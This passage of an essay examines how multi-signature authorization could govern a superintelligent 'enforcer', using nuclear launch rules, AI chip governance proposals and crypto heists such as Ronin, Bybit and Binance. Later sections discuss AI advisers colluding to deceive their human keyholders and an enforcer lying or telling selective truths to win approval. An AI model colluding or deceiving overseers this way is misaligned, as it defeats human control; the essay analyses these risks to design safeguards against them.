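The American two-person rule serves the "never" side. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each of the two people present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

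Even that is normally not enough, because a second centre in the same squadron must also send a launch vote. If only one centre votes, the missiles launch only after a delay, during which any of the other centres can cancel. This allows one centre to launch even if an enemy has destroyed the others. The designers thus avoided having to pick a single threshold. The enforcer's gate could likewise delay commands with too few signatures and let them through if nobody objects, at least where waiting too long would do more harm than acting wrongly.

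The two-person rule for nuclear launches is a limited precedent because it binds only the people who pass on and carry out the order. An American president can give that order alone. The rule therefore provides evidence about joint control over execution, which for the enforcer would mean control by the people who maintain the gate, but little evidence about joint decisions.

No one is known to have launched or detonated an American nuclear weapon without authority, but the two-person rule's contribution is hard to judge because nobody knows how many people would have tried without it. Routine checks under the rule have failed. In August 2007, crews at an air base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody missed the warheads for about 36 hours, because several people had skipped or botched their inspections. A second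 person adds little if both are used to assuming that everything is fine.

Operators who care more that commands always work when needed than that they are never misused may also defeat the locks. *When your security is too secure* (Baker, 2025), a mailing-list comment on the cryptologists' lost key, repeats a well-known story that the American launch code was eight zeros until 1977 because the generals distrusted the system. The story comes from Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, and the Air Force has denied it. The motive is plausible even if the story is false. Communities that feared a deadlock in wartime might be tempted to leave spare copies of their keys with an ally.

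### How a rule for changing the threshold can undo it

Suppose that a use of force needs seven signatures, but five communities can amend the rules. Five communities that want a war can first lower the threshold to five and then declare the war, so the effective threshold for using force is five.

The same trick works through other rules. If five communities can admit new members and the threshold stays at seven, they can reach it by admitting two puppets. They could also expel their opponents, reclassify an invasion as a rescue, or replace the gate's software. Each of these changes should require at least as many signatures as the most restricted command it could make easier. Raising the threshold needs protection too, because five communities that had just passed a rule in their own favour could otherwise raise the threshold to nine and make the rule almost permanent.

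Researchers have worked through similar problems for AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes fitting the chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor that can enforce rules on the chips' use. The power to update the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner "up to a quorum of states". In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine how such a quorum might operate. In their basic configuration, a small set of major states or blocs must all sign any change.

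They would also like rules about future rules, such as a ban on updates that disadvantage a particular state, but they doubt that anyone could express such a ban precisely enough for a chip to apply it. A ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive, is simpler. It protects users from abusive new restrictions, but it also prevents updates that respond to newly discovered dangers or force anyone to repair security flaws. A corresponding ratchet for the enforcer would let a quorum reduce its powers but never extend them, which would not help a community that relied on those powers for protection.

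### Who gains from deadlock

A high threshold protects minorities from new commands. Under a seven-of-nine rule, any three communities can block an order against themselves. But the rule also makes existing commands hard to revoke. Once seven communities have signed an open-ended blockade, three of its supporters can keep it going forever, even if the other six communities want to end it.

Aarne and Petrie find the same bias in their chip scheme. If every state has to sign a new restriction, the state most willing to take risks sets the level of risk for all. A bigger and more varied group of signers makes abuse harder, but it also takes longer to agree and probably includes someone more reckless.

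An alternative is to give states votes, possibly in different numbers, and require a supermajority. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes alone. (They put this at n − k votes, but it takes n − k + 1.) Without a veto, a state would have to fear rules that slowed the chips or models it depended on, perhaps to make it share its technology. But being able to overrule a single state might be useful if that state was becoming too powerful. States might agree to this if they were unsure which of them it would be used against. Smaller states could share one vote.

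Because advanced AI could affect humanity's survival, some people would want its development to continue only with the consent of every major party. Whether such a veto is attractive depends on what a deadlock does, and a deadlock may not hurt everyone equally. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that has found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. If chips shut down without regular updates, that state could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign the updates. A community that had secretly built an army would have a similar reason to hope that the enforcer froze.

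### What happens when no quorum forms

The enforcer needs advance instructions for when nobody can command it. It might continue with its existing commands, limit itself to its standing mandate, or stop altogether.

| Default | The northern blockade | Protection against raids | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Continues until a quorum lifts it | Continues | Supporters of existing commands |
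| Narrow | Ends on its expiry date | Continues | Opponents of existing commands |
| Stop | Ends | Ends | Communities strong enough to attack their neighbours |

Besides preventing the reuse of old signatures, an expiry date on a command therefore shifts the burden of finding a quorum from those who want to lift the blockade to those who want to extend it.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, each set of rules has a limited lifetime, for example three months, after which the chip locks down unless its owner has installed an update. This prevents anyone from continuing to run chips under old rules, but it also means that any failed negotiation could shut down the whole industry. Aarne and Petrie therefore let some fraction of the signers extend the current rules.

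Choosing that fraction brings back the original dilemma. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three signers must agree to an extension, any two can extort concessions from the third. One possible remedy is to keep each state's key in a device that will not sign two conflicting updates, though the details still need research.

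Aarne and Petrie also consider a narrow default, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose rules had expired would still allow small computations, and perhaps most uses other than developing new AI. Deadlock would then do less damage, and states might be more willing to give up their vetoes. But Aarne and Petrie expect this default to be very hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of advanced research indefinitely.

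The narrow default looks like the best of the three for the enforcer. The ban on raids and the right to leave would never need renewal, while blockades and other special measures would lapse without it. The drawback is that any mistake in the standing mandate would stay in force for as long as a deadlock lasted.

Choosing a default is itself a serious command, because it determines what happens when nobody can decide. British prime ministers make an extreme version of this choice alone and in secret, in sealed letters that tell the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The communities would presumably want the choice of default to require at least as many signatures as the most serious command it could replace.

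### Buterin's weekly signatures

The best-known proposal to make AI depend on regularly renewed consent uses the harshest default, which is that the hardware stops if consent lapses. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes this "soft pause button" in *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (2025), the Chinese version of an essay from that January. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it run only after receiving three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, giving people time to prepare. Buterin would choose this option only if legal liability for harm from AI proved too weak.

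The signatures would not name individual devices, so nobody could authorize one machine without authorizing all of them. Buterin sees this as protection against favouritism, since governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety laws. He also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to personal computers. He describes the scheme as a stopgap, because five years from now a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

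One objection is that states would not comply. Coinlive reports that one critic considers the pause naive without military enforcement. Buterin replied that it would be hard, but less so than other kinds of pause, because the important decisions would come before the crisis, when manufacturers installed the chips. A state that wanted to cheat later would need months to make new hardware. This answer assumes the chips resist tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a more detailed version, in which chips run only individually approved tasks. It estimates that this is two to five years away and warns that making such a system robust on existing hardware could be very difficult.

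NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which does not discuss Buterin's plan, argues that kill switches create "single points of failure" that adversaries could exploit. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the question, but a flaw that let an attacker block the weekly signatures could stop industrial AI everywhere at once. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #99* that Buterin's wider programme is too averse to central authority to solve the biggest problems.

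The three-of-three rule also has the weakness that spoiled the cryptologists' election, because any one body could halt the hardware, deliberately or by accident. If each body independently failed to sign one week in a hundred, the chance of at least one unintended shutdown in a year would be 79 percent. A two-of-three rule would reduce this to about 1.5 percent, but two bodies could then keep the machines running after the third had seen a reason to stop them. Overlapping signatures, each valid for a month, would leave time to replace a lost key without removing anyone's veto, but a deliberate pause could then take up to a month to begin.

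## When many keys amount to few independent holders

The odds calculated for the nine communities assume that the keys are independent, meaning that losing one does not change the chance of losing another. Keys that depend on the same building, program or employer are not independent, so a five-of-nine rule that relies on them is weaker than it looks.

### Counting compromises instead of keys

The smallest number of separate compromises that gives an attacker k keys is a better measure of the risk of capture than k itself. To find it, the communities list everything whose failure would expose at least one key, such as a clerk, a cloud company, a program or a government, and note which keys each would expose. They then look for the fewest items on the list that together expose k keys. Suppose four of the nine communities bought the same signing device and three others keep their keys at the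 same bank. A thief who defeats the device's security and robs the bank has seven keys, so capture under a five-of-nine rule takes only two compromises. The same method measures the risk of deadlock if the communities look for n − k + 1 keys instead of k.

Srinivasan and Lee, in *Quantifying Decentralization*, proposed a similar measure for cryptocurrencies. They divide a network into essential subsystems, such as miners, exchanges and software. For each subsystem, they count how many entities an attacker would have to compromise to control most of it, and the smallest count is the network's score. On data from 2017, Bitcoin and Ethereum both scored 1, because most computers on each network ran the same program. Edinburgh Blockchain Lab's *Consensus Layer* applies the measure only to mining and staking power, which would miss that weakness.

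The score depends on which parts of the system are listed as essential. Srinivasan and Lee point out that Ethereum would also score 1 if its "founder and spokesman" counted as essential. The score also ignores how difficult a compromise would be, though robbing one well-guarded vault may be harder than fooling five careless clerks. It is most useful for finding dependencies that nobody had thought about.

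MobileCoin, a payment network, had ten validators, but they were not all independent. Ndolo, Henningsen and Florian (2021), in *Crawling the MobileCoin Quorum System*, queried them every hour for three months. Each validator required the agreement of seven of the other nine, which amounts to an eight-of-ten rule. Seven organizations ran the ten machines, but one of them ran three, enough to block every decision. Seven machines were in the Netherlands, so a Dutch ban could also have stopped the network. Microsoft hosted nine, more than a quorum, and could in principle have seized control of them, though Ndolo and colleagues thought this highly unlikely.

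A security precaution had caused much of this concentration. MobileCoin required a type of Intel processor that protects data even from the machine's owner, and few hosting companies offered it. Communities that insisted on the best available hardware for their keys could end up sharing a supplier for the same reason.

### How one company came to control five of Ronin's nine keys

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game *Axie Infinity*. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum through a "bridge", a pool of deposits that paid out when five of nine validators signed a withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, and the Axie DAO, a separate organization connected with the game, ran another.

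In November 2021 Axie Infinity had so many users that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO to help it distribute free transactions. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

Attackers later compromised one Sky Mavis employee through spear-phishing, the use of deceptive messages written for a particular target. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that the attackers used the employee's access to enter the company's systems and reach its four validators. They needed one more signature to reach five, and they got the DAO's through a Sky Mavis server that handled the free transactions and could still obtain it.

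On 23 March 2022 the attackers withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, in two transactions. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, so it discovered the theft only on 29 March, when a user reported that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI valued the stolen ether at $620 million and blamed hackers linked to the North Korean government.

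The thieves needed to compromise only one company to meet the five-key requirement, because anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could get five signatures. Revoking the old permission that gave Sky Mavis access to the fifth signature would have raised the number of compromises needed only to two, since Sky Mavis and any one of the other five validators would still have made a quorum.

### Whether the eight-of-nine rule cured the cause

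Ronin's operators originally required five signatures because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. They accepted a greater risk of capture to avoid deadlock. They raised the threshold to eight immediately after discovering the theft.

The new rule would have stopped the same attack, because even with the DAO's permission still in force, someone who controlled Sky Mavis would have needed three more signatures. If the remaining validators were truly independent, the measure would have risen from one to four. But the higher threshold did not separate the keys that Sky Mavis held, and it let any two validators block withdrawals, so Sky Mavis could have blocked them alone.

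Ronin also replaced the compromised validators and began adding new ones. When it published its fuller account, it had 11 and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. It described the small number of validators as the root cause of the attack, but this seems incomplete, because 21 validators would have been no safer than nine if one company could sign for a quorum of them. Revoking old permissions and finding out who can sign for whom addresses that problem more directly and takes mainly administrative work.

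The bridge failed again in August 2024, this time without any stolen keys. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that an upgrade approved through Ronin's governance process made the bridge use the wrong vote threshold. According to Three Sigma's *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge*, the new software had left the minimum at zero, so any signature would pass and an attacker could capture the bridge without compromising a single keyholder.

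The people who exploited the mistake took about 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC, then returned the money for a $500,000 reward. The bridge held more than $850 million, but the software capped how much of each currency a single transaction could withdraw. Ronin credited this cap with preventing further damage. Because a thief can repeat a capped transaction, the cap mostly gave Ronin time to respond, and it paused the bridge about 40 minutes after noticing the first withdrawal. The enforcer's gate could similarly cap the number of ships stopped per command and per month.

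### A hundred keyholders and one networking library

Chainflip, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, had far more keyholders than Ronin. As its *System Overview* explains, 150 validators held shares of a vault key under FROST, and any 100 could sign. In an article promoting this design, Chainflip promised "No Single Point of Failure" and said that, unlike with Ronin, an attacker could not target a single company's servers.

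On 21 November 2026 someone took about $12.6 million from Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults, nearly everything in them. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), published two days later, says that the signatures were valid but that the network had never requested them. The attacker had registered a validator account with the minimum deposit the day before the theft. The account never became one of the 150 validators, but registering let it connect to them, because a newcomer has to communicate with them before it can join.

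Chainflip's investigation suggests that the attacker used these connections to exploit a memory-handling flaw in a ready-made networking library that the validators' program relied on. The flaw let the attacker run code on validators' machines and copy their key shares. Chainflip cautions that some steps are "not yet fully confirmed". If this explanation is right, a rule that nominally required 100 keyholders had an independence measure of one.

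Replacing the keys regularly did not help. Molly White, who catalogues cryptocurrency failures, notes that Chainflip changed its key every three days, but the first theft came less than 20 hours after the attacker registered. Fresh keys on the same machines would have been exposed to the same flaw. Chainflip forced a key change during the attack, finishing at 08:21, but Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* reports that the thief took another 10.48 bitcoin with the old key three hours later.

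An automatic monitor had detected the first theft within eight minutes. It was still being tested and had raised false alarms before, so Chainflip had not connected it to the system that alerts staff. By the time a team member raised the alarm, the Ethereum vault had been empty for half an hour.

Chainflip's account does not suggest that the mathematics of FROST failed. Liquid, another network linked to Bitcoin, also lost money in 2026 through a bug in the software around its cryptography. Narula (2026), in *liquid hack*, argues that a formal proof of the cryptographic code would not have helped, because the mistake was in how the system labelled stored results. A proof would have had to cover the whole system, which is much harder. The same applies to a gate, whose networking code and clock can be shared weaknesses even if its signature scheme is perfect.

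### Adding a shared flaw to the odds

With a 5 percent chance of losing each key in a year, independent thefts give an attacker five of nine keys about once in 30,000 years. Now suppose that all nine communities use the same software, and that there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone finds a flaw exposing every key. This is a common-cause failure, and the total chance of capture becomes

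0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0000332 = 0.01003,

or about one in 100. The shared flaw contributes roughly 300 times as much as the independent thefts. Raising the threshold barely matters any more. Going from five signatures to nine reduces the chance of capture from 1.003 to 1.000 percent, at the price of frequent deadlock.

Using different software makes a much larger difference. The table assumes that each program independently has a 1 percent chance of such a flaw, that a flaw exposes only the communities using that program, and that the 5 percent risk to each key remains.

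| Programs in use | Capture with five of nine | Capture with seven of nine |
|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Three, each used by three communities | 1 in 770 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Nine, one for each community | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 12 million |

A higher threshold becomes useful again once the keys depend on different software. If they are divided among three programs, a flaw in one program exposes three keys. A thief who needs five keys then has to steal only two more, while one who needs seven has to steal four more or find a second flaw.

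Nine programs would cost far more to write and audit than one, and each would probably get less scrutiny. They might still be worth it. If each were five times as likely to have a serious flaw, the chance of capture under the five-of-nine rule would be about 1 in 1,300, still much lower than with a single program. The programs would also have to work together, which is easier with separate signatures than with FROST.

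Assuming that flaws are independent is too optimistic. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written separately. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Nine programs can also use the same networking library, as Chainflip's validators did, or run on processors with the same defect. The communities would have to trace each program's components before counting it as separate.

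### Bribing or coercing a quorum

Theft and bugs give someone keys against the holders' wishes. But if five holders willingly sign a bad command, they break no cryptographic guarantee, and better software doesn't help against them.

Under a five-of-nine rule, a briber needs to pay only the five cheapest holders, so the price is the same even if the other four can't be bribed. He can also promise to pay only if the command goes through, so a failed attempt costs him little. Each holder may then reason that if the command will pass anyway, refusing would only forfeit the money.

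Secret ballots make it harder to buy votes because the buyer can't check how anyone voted. A plain multisignature lacks this protection because the signatures that let investigators identify a guilty quorum also let a briber confirm that the holders he paid have signed. Hiding the signers' names from the public would not solve this, because a holder could privately show the briber a signed copy. A waiting period during which any signer can withdraw would help more, since the briber could not be sure that a signature would last, but commands that have to wait are useless in an emergency. The communities could also reward holders who report an offer.

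Some networks try to deter dishonesty by requiring deposits. Chainflip argued that validators who attacked it would lose more than they gained. The thief never became an active validator, so he risked at most a minimum deposit. Deposits would protect the enforcer even less, because five communities that commanded it could order it to return whatever they had forfeited.

Threatening key holders can cost less than bribing them, particularly when they live under one government. Multichain, another exchange network, shows how one arrest can matter when one person actually controls the keys. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the Singapore High Court recorded a customer's claim that Multichain had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control". The company did not contest the case, so the court did not test the claim at trial. But Blockworks' *Multichain*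 reports that the team admitted all the servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account. Chinese police detained him in May 2023 and confiscated his devices, and the team lost access. More than $127 million left the network that July.

If the holders are spread across jurisdictions, no single police force can reach a quorum. The nine communities already have this advantage if each really governs itself. The enforcer's standing mandate also forbids invasion, the crudest form of pressure, but it does less against blackmail or against a community that controls its neighbours' water. Spreading the holders out also makes it harder for them to meet urgently and exposes them to more governments, any of which might block a key even if it cannot capture the enforcer.

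### Who appoints the keyholders

Someone who can appoint enough keyholders to meet the threshold doesn't need to bribe any of them. The list of possible compromises should therefore include every office that can appoint, dismiss or replace a holder. If a command requires five of nine keys and a single league council fills six of the nine positions, an attacker needs to compromise only the council, even if all six holders are honest and well protected.

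Chainflip auctions up to 150 validator positions to the highest bidders, according to its *Introduction* for validators. This keeps the network open to newcomers, but a rich enough buyer could win many positions through separate accounts, and the list of validators would not show that they had one owner. Auctioning the enforcer's keys would let people buy control over its use of force.

Separate holders can also have power over the first group. Chainflip's *governance and security* describes governance keys. Validators choose the holders of these keys and should be able to expel them. The keys could belong to a group or even to one person, although Chainflip doubts that validators would vote for that. During the November theft, the governance keyholders ordered the emergency key change within half an hour of the first responder's arrival. An enforcer would also need someone able to act that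 quickly, but whoever can replace the keys in an emergency could declare a false one. Letting the emergency body suspend commands but not install new keyholders would limit this danger, though the suspension would last longer.

Another option is to have different bodies appoint the keyholders. One community might elect its keyholder, another might have a court choose, and a third might rotate the job among its towns. With staggered terms, one year's elections could not replace a quorum. The drawback is that nobody could quickly dismiss a holder who turned out to be incompetent or corrupt.

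The communities could also choose holders by lot, which removes the appointing office. If a fifth of the eligible people would sign anything for a conspiracy, a random panel of nine has about a 2 percent chance of including at least five of them. That risk is acceptable for one command but not for a panel redrawn every week, because the conspirators would have a 64 percent chance of controlling at least one panel within a year. With 101 people and a threshold of 51, the chance per draw falls to around one in 100 billion.

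That calculation holds only if the draw is fair and the pool is not already mostly corrupt. Anyone who could predict or bias the random numbers used in the draw could choose the panel. People drawn at random may also know little about signing devices or the dispute they are deciding. Longer terms would let them learn, but would also give bribers more time to find them.

Even fair appointments cannot keep the holders' interests separate forever. Nine communities that start out with very different interests may gradually trade, intermarry and borrow from one another until they form two or three blocs. The number of independent holders then falls, even though no key has changed hands and no rule has changed. Srinivasan and Lee suggest recording their measure over time, and the communities could do the same every few years, examining debts and alliances as well as computers. They would also need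 to decide what to do if two communities had become one in practice. Taking away a key would punish peaceful cooperation, and whoever judged when two communities counted as one would have a new way to remove opponents.

### When the keyholders rely on similar AI advisers

Commands to a superintelligence may be too complicated for people to assess alone, so keyholders will probably ask AI systems for advice. If five communities always follow the same model, compromising that model yields five signatures. Even if they use different models, those models might cooperate against the people they advise.

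The engineer Eric Drexler examined this danger in a 2019 report, which he adapted for *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He was concerned with groups of superintelligent systems that answer questions, and asked when they could successfully collude to deceive people. His six conditions that favour collusion fit the nine advisers uncomfortably well:

| What helps collusion, according to Drexler | Nine advisers under a five-of-nine rule |
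|---|---|
| Few participants | There are only nine |
| Partial collusion is enough | Five can succeed even if four refuse |
| The participants are similar | Communities may buy the same leading model |
| They can communicate freely | Advisers may negotiate on their communities' behalf |
| They decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each signed command shows who cooperated last time |
| They all know that these conditions hold | The rules are public |

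Drexler proposes reversing the conditions that favour collusion. Designers can use many different systems, restrict their communication, and have some look for faults in the others' answers. They can also use fixed models that start each question with no memory of earlier cooperation. He argues that such arrangements are practical and that people could get trustworthy answers from individually untrustworthy systems. His argument rests on elementary game theory, and he does not offer an experiment in which superintelligent systems tried to collude and failed.

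Drexler wants collusion to fail unless everyone takes part, so that a single honest critic can expose a deception. A five-of-nine threshold undermines this condition because five other signers can approve a command and ignore the critic. Requiring all nine signatures would restore the condition but would usually produce deadlock. The communities could instead let any adviser delay a command for a week by documenting an objection, which would give people time to examine the objection. Advisers could abuse this by objecting to everything, but if objections were limited, conspirators could wait until the honest critics had used theirs up.

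Removing memory also has a drawback, because an adviser that sees each command in isolation can't notice that twelve modest orders, one a month, have taken a community's entire fleet. One compromise would be to give the full history to a few critics that have no contact with the others.

### Five communities vote to subjugate four

Suppose five of nine communities vote openly to make the other four hand over half their harvest every year, and order the enforcer to seize the grain if the four refuse. Nobody has stolen a key, taken a bribe or lied about the order. All five councils have debated and signed it, and the text specifies the amount, the dates and the communities affected. A gate that only counts signatures will let the order through.

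The order might not even violate the common rules. Those rules forbid one community from raiding another, but here the enforcer takes the grain. They also let anyone leave, and residents of the four communities still can, although they would have to abandon their farms and perhaps move to one of the communities that robbed them. The order may also have little popular support. If the communities are equally large and each decides by simple majority, just over half the people in five of them, or about 28 percent of the league, can command the enforcer.

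A seven-of-nine rule would protect these four, but not two communities against the other seven. Only unanimity protects every community. James Madison, defending the proposed US constitution in 1787, hoped that a large and varied republic would make oppressive majorities less likely because fewer people would share a motive to oppress. Nine communities with shifting disagreements might have some of that protection, but it is weakest when a lasting division, such as religion or access to good land, puts the same five on one side every time.

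The more direct remedy is to limit what any quorum may order. A first limit could bar quorums from using the enforcer to do to a community what the common rules forbid other communities to do to it. That would rule out the harvest order, but it might also rule out taxes to maintain the enforcer, which take property too. The communities could make an exception for taxes that follow the same formula for everyone. Five inland communities could still tax fishing boats, so the formula would also need to cap each community's total burden.

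Another possible limit is to require the consent of any community that a command targets. This would protect communities from demands for tribute, but it would also let the northern raiders veto a blockade of their own harbour. The rules could make an exception for measures against violence, with a fixed maximum length and no power to seize land or prevent people from leaving. A majority would then have an incentive to describe its enemies as violent, so someone would have to judge whether a raid had happened.

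A gate can enforce some of these limits without judging anything. It can reject a blockade of more than thirty days, a tax above a fixed share, or a third seizure in the same year, much as Ronin's bridge capped withdrawals when its vote count failed. Deciding whether an order amounts to subjugation is harder because it requires judgment, whether by a court or by the enforcer. If the communities set up a court, they again have to settle who appoints its members. Leaving the decision to the enforcer gives it the power to refuse valid commands.

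Strict limits can also prevent justified action. If four communities were secretly building a weapon that could kill everyone else, the other five might need to search their territory before an attack began, but a firm rule against entering a community without its consent would stop them. An override requiring eight signatures would not help, because the four could refuse to sign. The communities might reasonably accept that risk for most commands but write a narrow exception for such weapons before anyone knows who will be searched.

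## What a valid authorization does not show

The five communities that voted to take their neighbours' grain knew what they were signing. A quorum can also authorize a harmful command that its members would have refused if they had understood it, and counting signatures doesn't distinguish the two cases.

A quorum protects against a bad command only if enough key holders would refuse it. Except by luck, they will refuse it only if they recognize that it is bad, which depends on information they may not control.

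Each of these claims has exceptions. Holders who recognize a bad command may still sign it because they were bribed or threatened, or because they feel someone else would have objected if anything were wrong. A holder can also refuse a bad command without recognizing that it is bad, by rejecting every command she doesn't fully understand. That is a sensible rule for a blockade that can wait a week, but if every community followed it strictly, the league might never use a superintelligence for anything complicated. Some information is also easy to check. If a command is supposed to stop raiders gathering in the northern harbour, the eastern community can send someone to look.

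### How well nine holders catch a bad command

Suppose each of the nine holders independently has the same chance of recognizing a harmful command and refusing it. The deadlock formula then gives the probability that they block the command, with the chance that a holder refuses in place of the chance that a holder is unavailable.

| Chance that each holder refuses | Blocked by a single commander | Blocked under five of nine | Blocked under seven of nine |
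|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 54% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09% | 5.3% |

A five-of-nine quorum does better than one commander if the holders usually recognize bad commands, and worse if they usually miss them. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect of majority voting in 1785. Raising the threshold to seven helps when bad commands are moderately hard to recognize, but does little when the danger is hard for anyone to see. It also means that cautious holders will block more good commands.

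The table assumes that the holders judge independently. If all nine read the same summary of the command and trust it completely, they will all refuse or all sign. If that summary reveals the danger 70 percent of the time, the holders will block a dangerous command 70 percent of the time under any threshold.

### What the signers at Bybit saw

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from a multisignature wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Employees had used a web page run by Safe, which supplied the multisignature software, to prepare a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. Three people, including the chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved the transfer on separate hardware devices, and all three signatures were genuine.

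The attackers had taken over the computer of a developer at Safe and used his access to alter the web page. The new code stayed inactive until somebody used Bybit's wallet. It then displayed the expected transfer but sent the signing devices a different instruction, one for the wallet to run the attackers' code with full access to the wallet's settings. That code contained a function named "transfer" that moved no money but replaced the program that determined who could spend from the wallet. The attackers could then empty the wallet without further signatures, and they restored the original web page about two minutes later.

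This was blind signing, in which someone authorizes a command whose real content they cannot see or understand. The hardware devices kept the private keys safe, but they showed the instruction in a hard-to-read form, so the signers relied on the web page. Extra signers would not have helped if they had relied on the same page.

### Fifty notes signed by Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance's incident report at length. The report traces the attack to June, when an engineer on the team that manages the company's wallets downloaded a tampered tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September they interviewed another engineer for a fake job and gave him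 an assignment containing malware. In October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to reach the machines of two wallet engineers, one of whom had a token that let him install software on Binance's servers.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers used that token to run a script against the wallet-signing service. The service signs customers' withdrawals around the clock without human approval, so the attackers didn't have to fool anyone at the last step. The first transfers left at 20:05 UTC. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times, reports that the last one left at 23:56, long after Binance had started trying to stop the theft.

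The largest loss came from a single Ethereum wallet that held more than $2.5 billion. Since 2025, a short signed note has been enough to put an Ethereum wallet under the rules of a chosen program. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, uses public blockchain records to reconstruct how the attackers used this feature. A note is valid only if it carries the wallet's next serial number, and that number kept changing because the wallet was busy. The attackers therefore had the service sign fifty notes with consecutive numbers. Ethereum accepted one and ignored the other 49. About three minutes later, the attackers' program moved roughly $2.53 billion in one transaction. It also drained a second account, which had been set to accept commands only from the first wallet.

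Serial numbers stop people from reusing an old order, but they don't help if the signer will sign fifty versions of a new one. The note also stayed in force after the theft until the wallet's own key signed a cancellation. Reuters reports that Binance had to build new procedures to revoke such authorizations, which slowed its response. The communities should write and practise the procedure for cancelling a command before they need it.

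FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid concluded early on that a private key had leaked. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, said that the company had found no evidence of a leak, and Donnelly also thinks that nobody stole the keys. Blockchain records alone can't settle the question, because a signature looks the same whether a thief copied the key or misused the service that holds it. Binance can examine its own logs, but it also has an interest in the answer. It has revised one part of its account, having at first suspected a single compromised laptop and later found further points of breach, according to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026). The FBI blames North Korean hackers, and North Korea denies it.

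### Dividing a key without dividing a decision

Binance reportedly used MPC to distribute signing among several machines. That would have protected the key from a thief who broke into one of them, but it could not stop a false request if every machine computed its part whenever the signing service sent a request. An attacker would then need only one compromise, that of the signing service, however many shares there were.

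Dividing the key was still useful if Binance is right that the key did not leak. Attackers who can only submit requests lose their power when someone cuts off their access and cancels any notes they have obtained. By contrast, the thief who reconstructed THORChain's whole key could have kept signing from anywhere.

Splitting a key among several machines divides the decision only if each machine runs an independent check before signing. One might compare every payment with the customers' withdrawal requests, and another might enforce a daily limit using its own records. If both got their data from the server that asked for the signatures, an attacker who controlled that server could satisfy both checks. Similarly, nine communities with separate keys make only one decision if each automatically signs whatever the league's secretariat sends it.

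Bybit is a closer precedent than Binance's hot wallets for a council whose human keyholders debate each command. Binance's wallets show what happens when authorization becomes automatic, and a council would be tempted to automate it if the enforcer needed hundreds of commands a day.

In both thefts, the signature most valuable to the thieves changed who could give orders. The Bybit signers unknowingly replaced their wallet's program, and Binance's service instructed a wallet to run someone else's program. Any delegation of power, like a change to the rules, should therefore need the gate's highest threshold.

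### When the enforcer explains its own commands

An expert with a clean computer could have explained to the Bybit signers what they were about to approve, but a superintelligence may recommend commands that no human expert can evaluate. Suppose it asks the communities to close three harbours for a season so that fish stocks can recover. Even if the text is clear and the signing devices work properly, whether the command is wise depends on how fish stocks, food prices and nine communities would respond, and the enforcer may be the only one able to forecast that.

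If the enforcer wanted the closure for another reason, it could lie about the fish. It could also tell the truth selectively, which is harder to catch because every fact the holders check would be correct. Even an honest enforcer might have to compress its reasoning so much that the holders could judge only the summary.

### What persuasion experiments have measured

In experiments, conversations with language models have modestly changed people's opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest such experiment in 2025, with almost 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale after a short conversation. Compared with a control group, the setup most heavily optimized for persuasion moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had initially disagreed. The models persuaded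 mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

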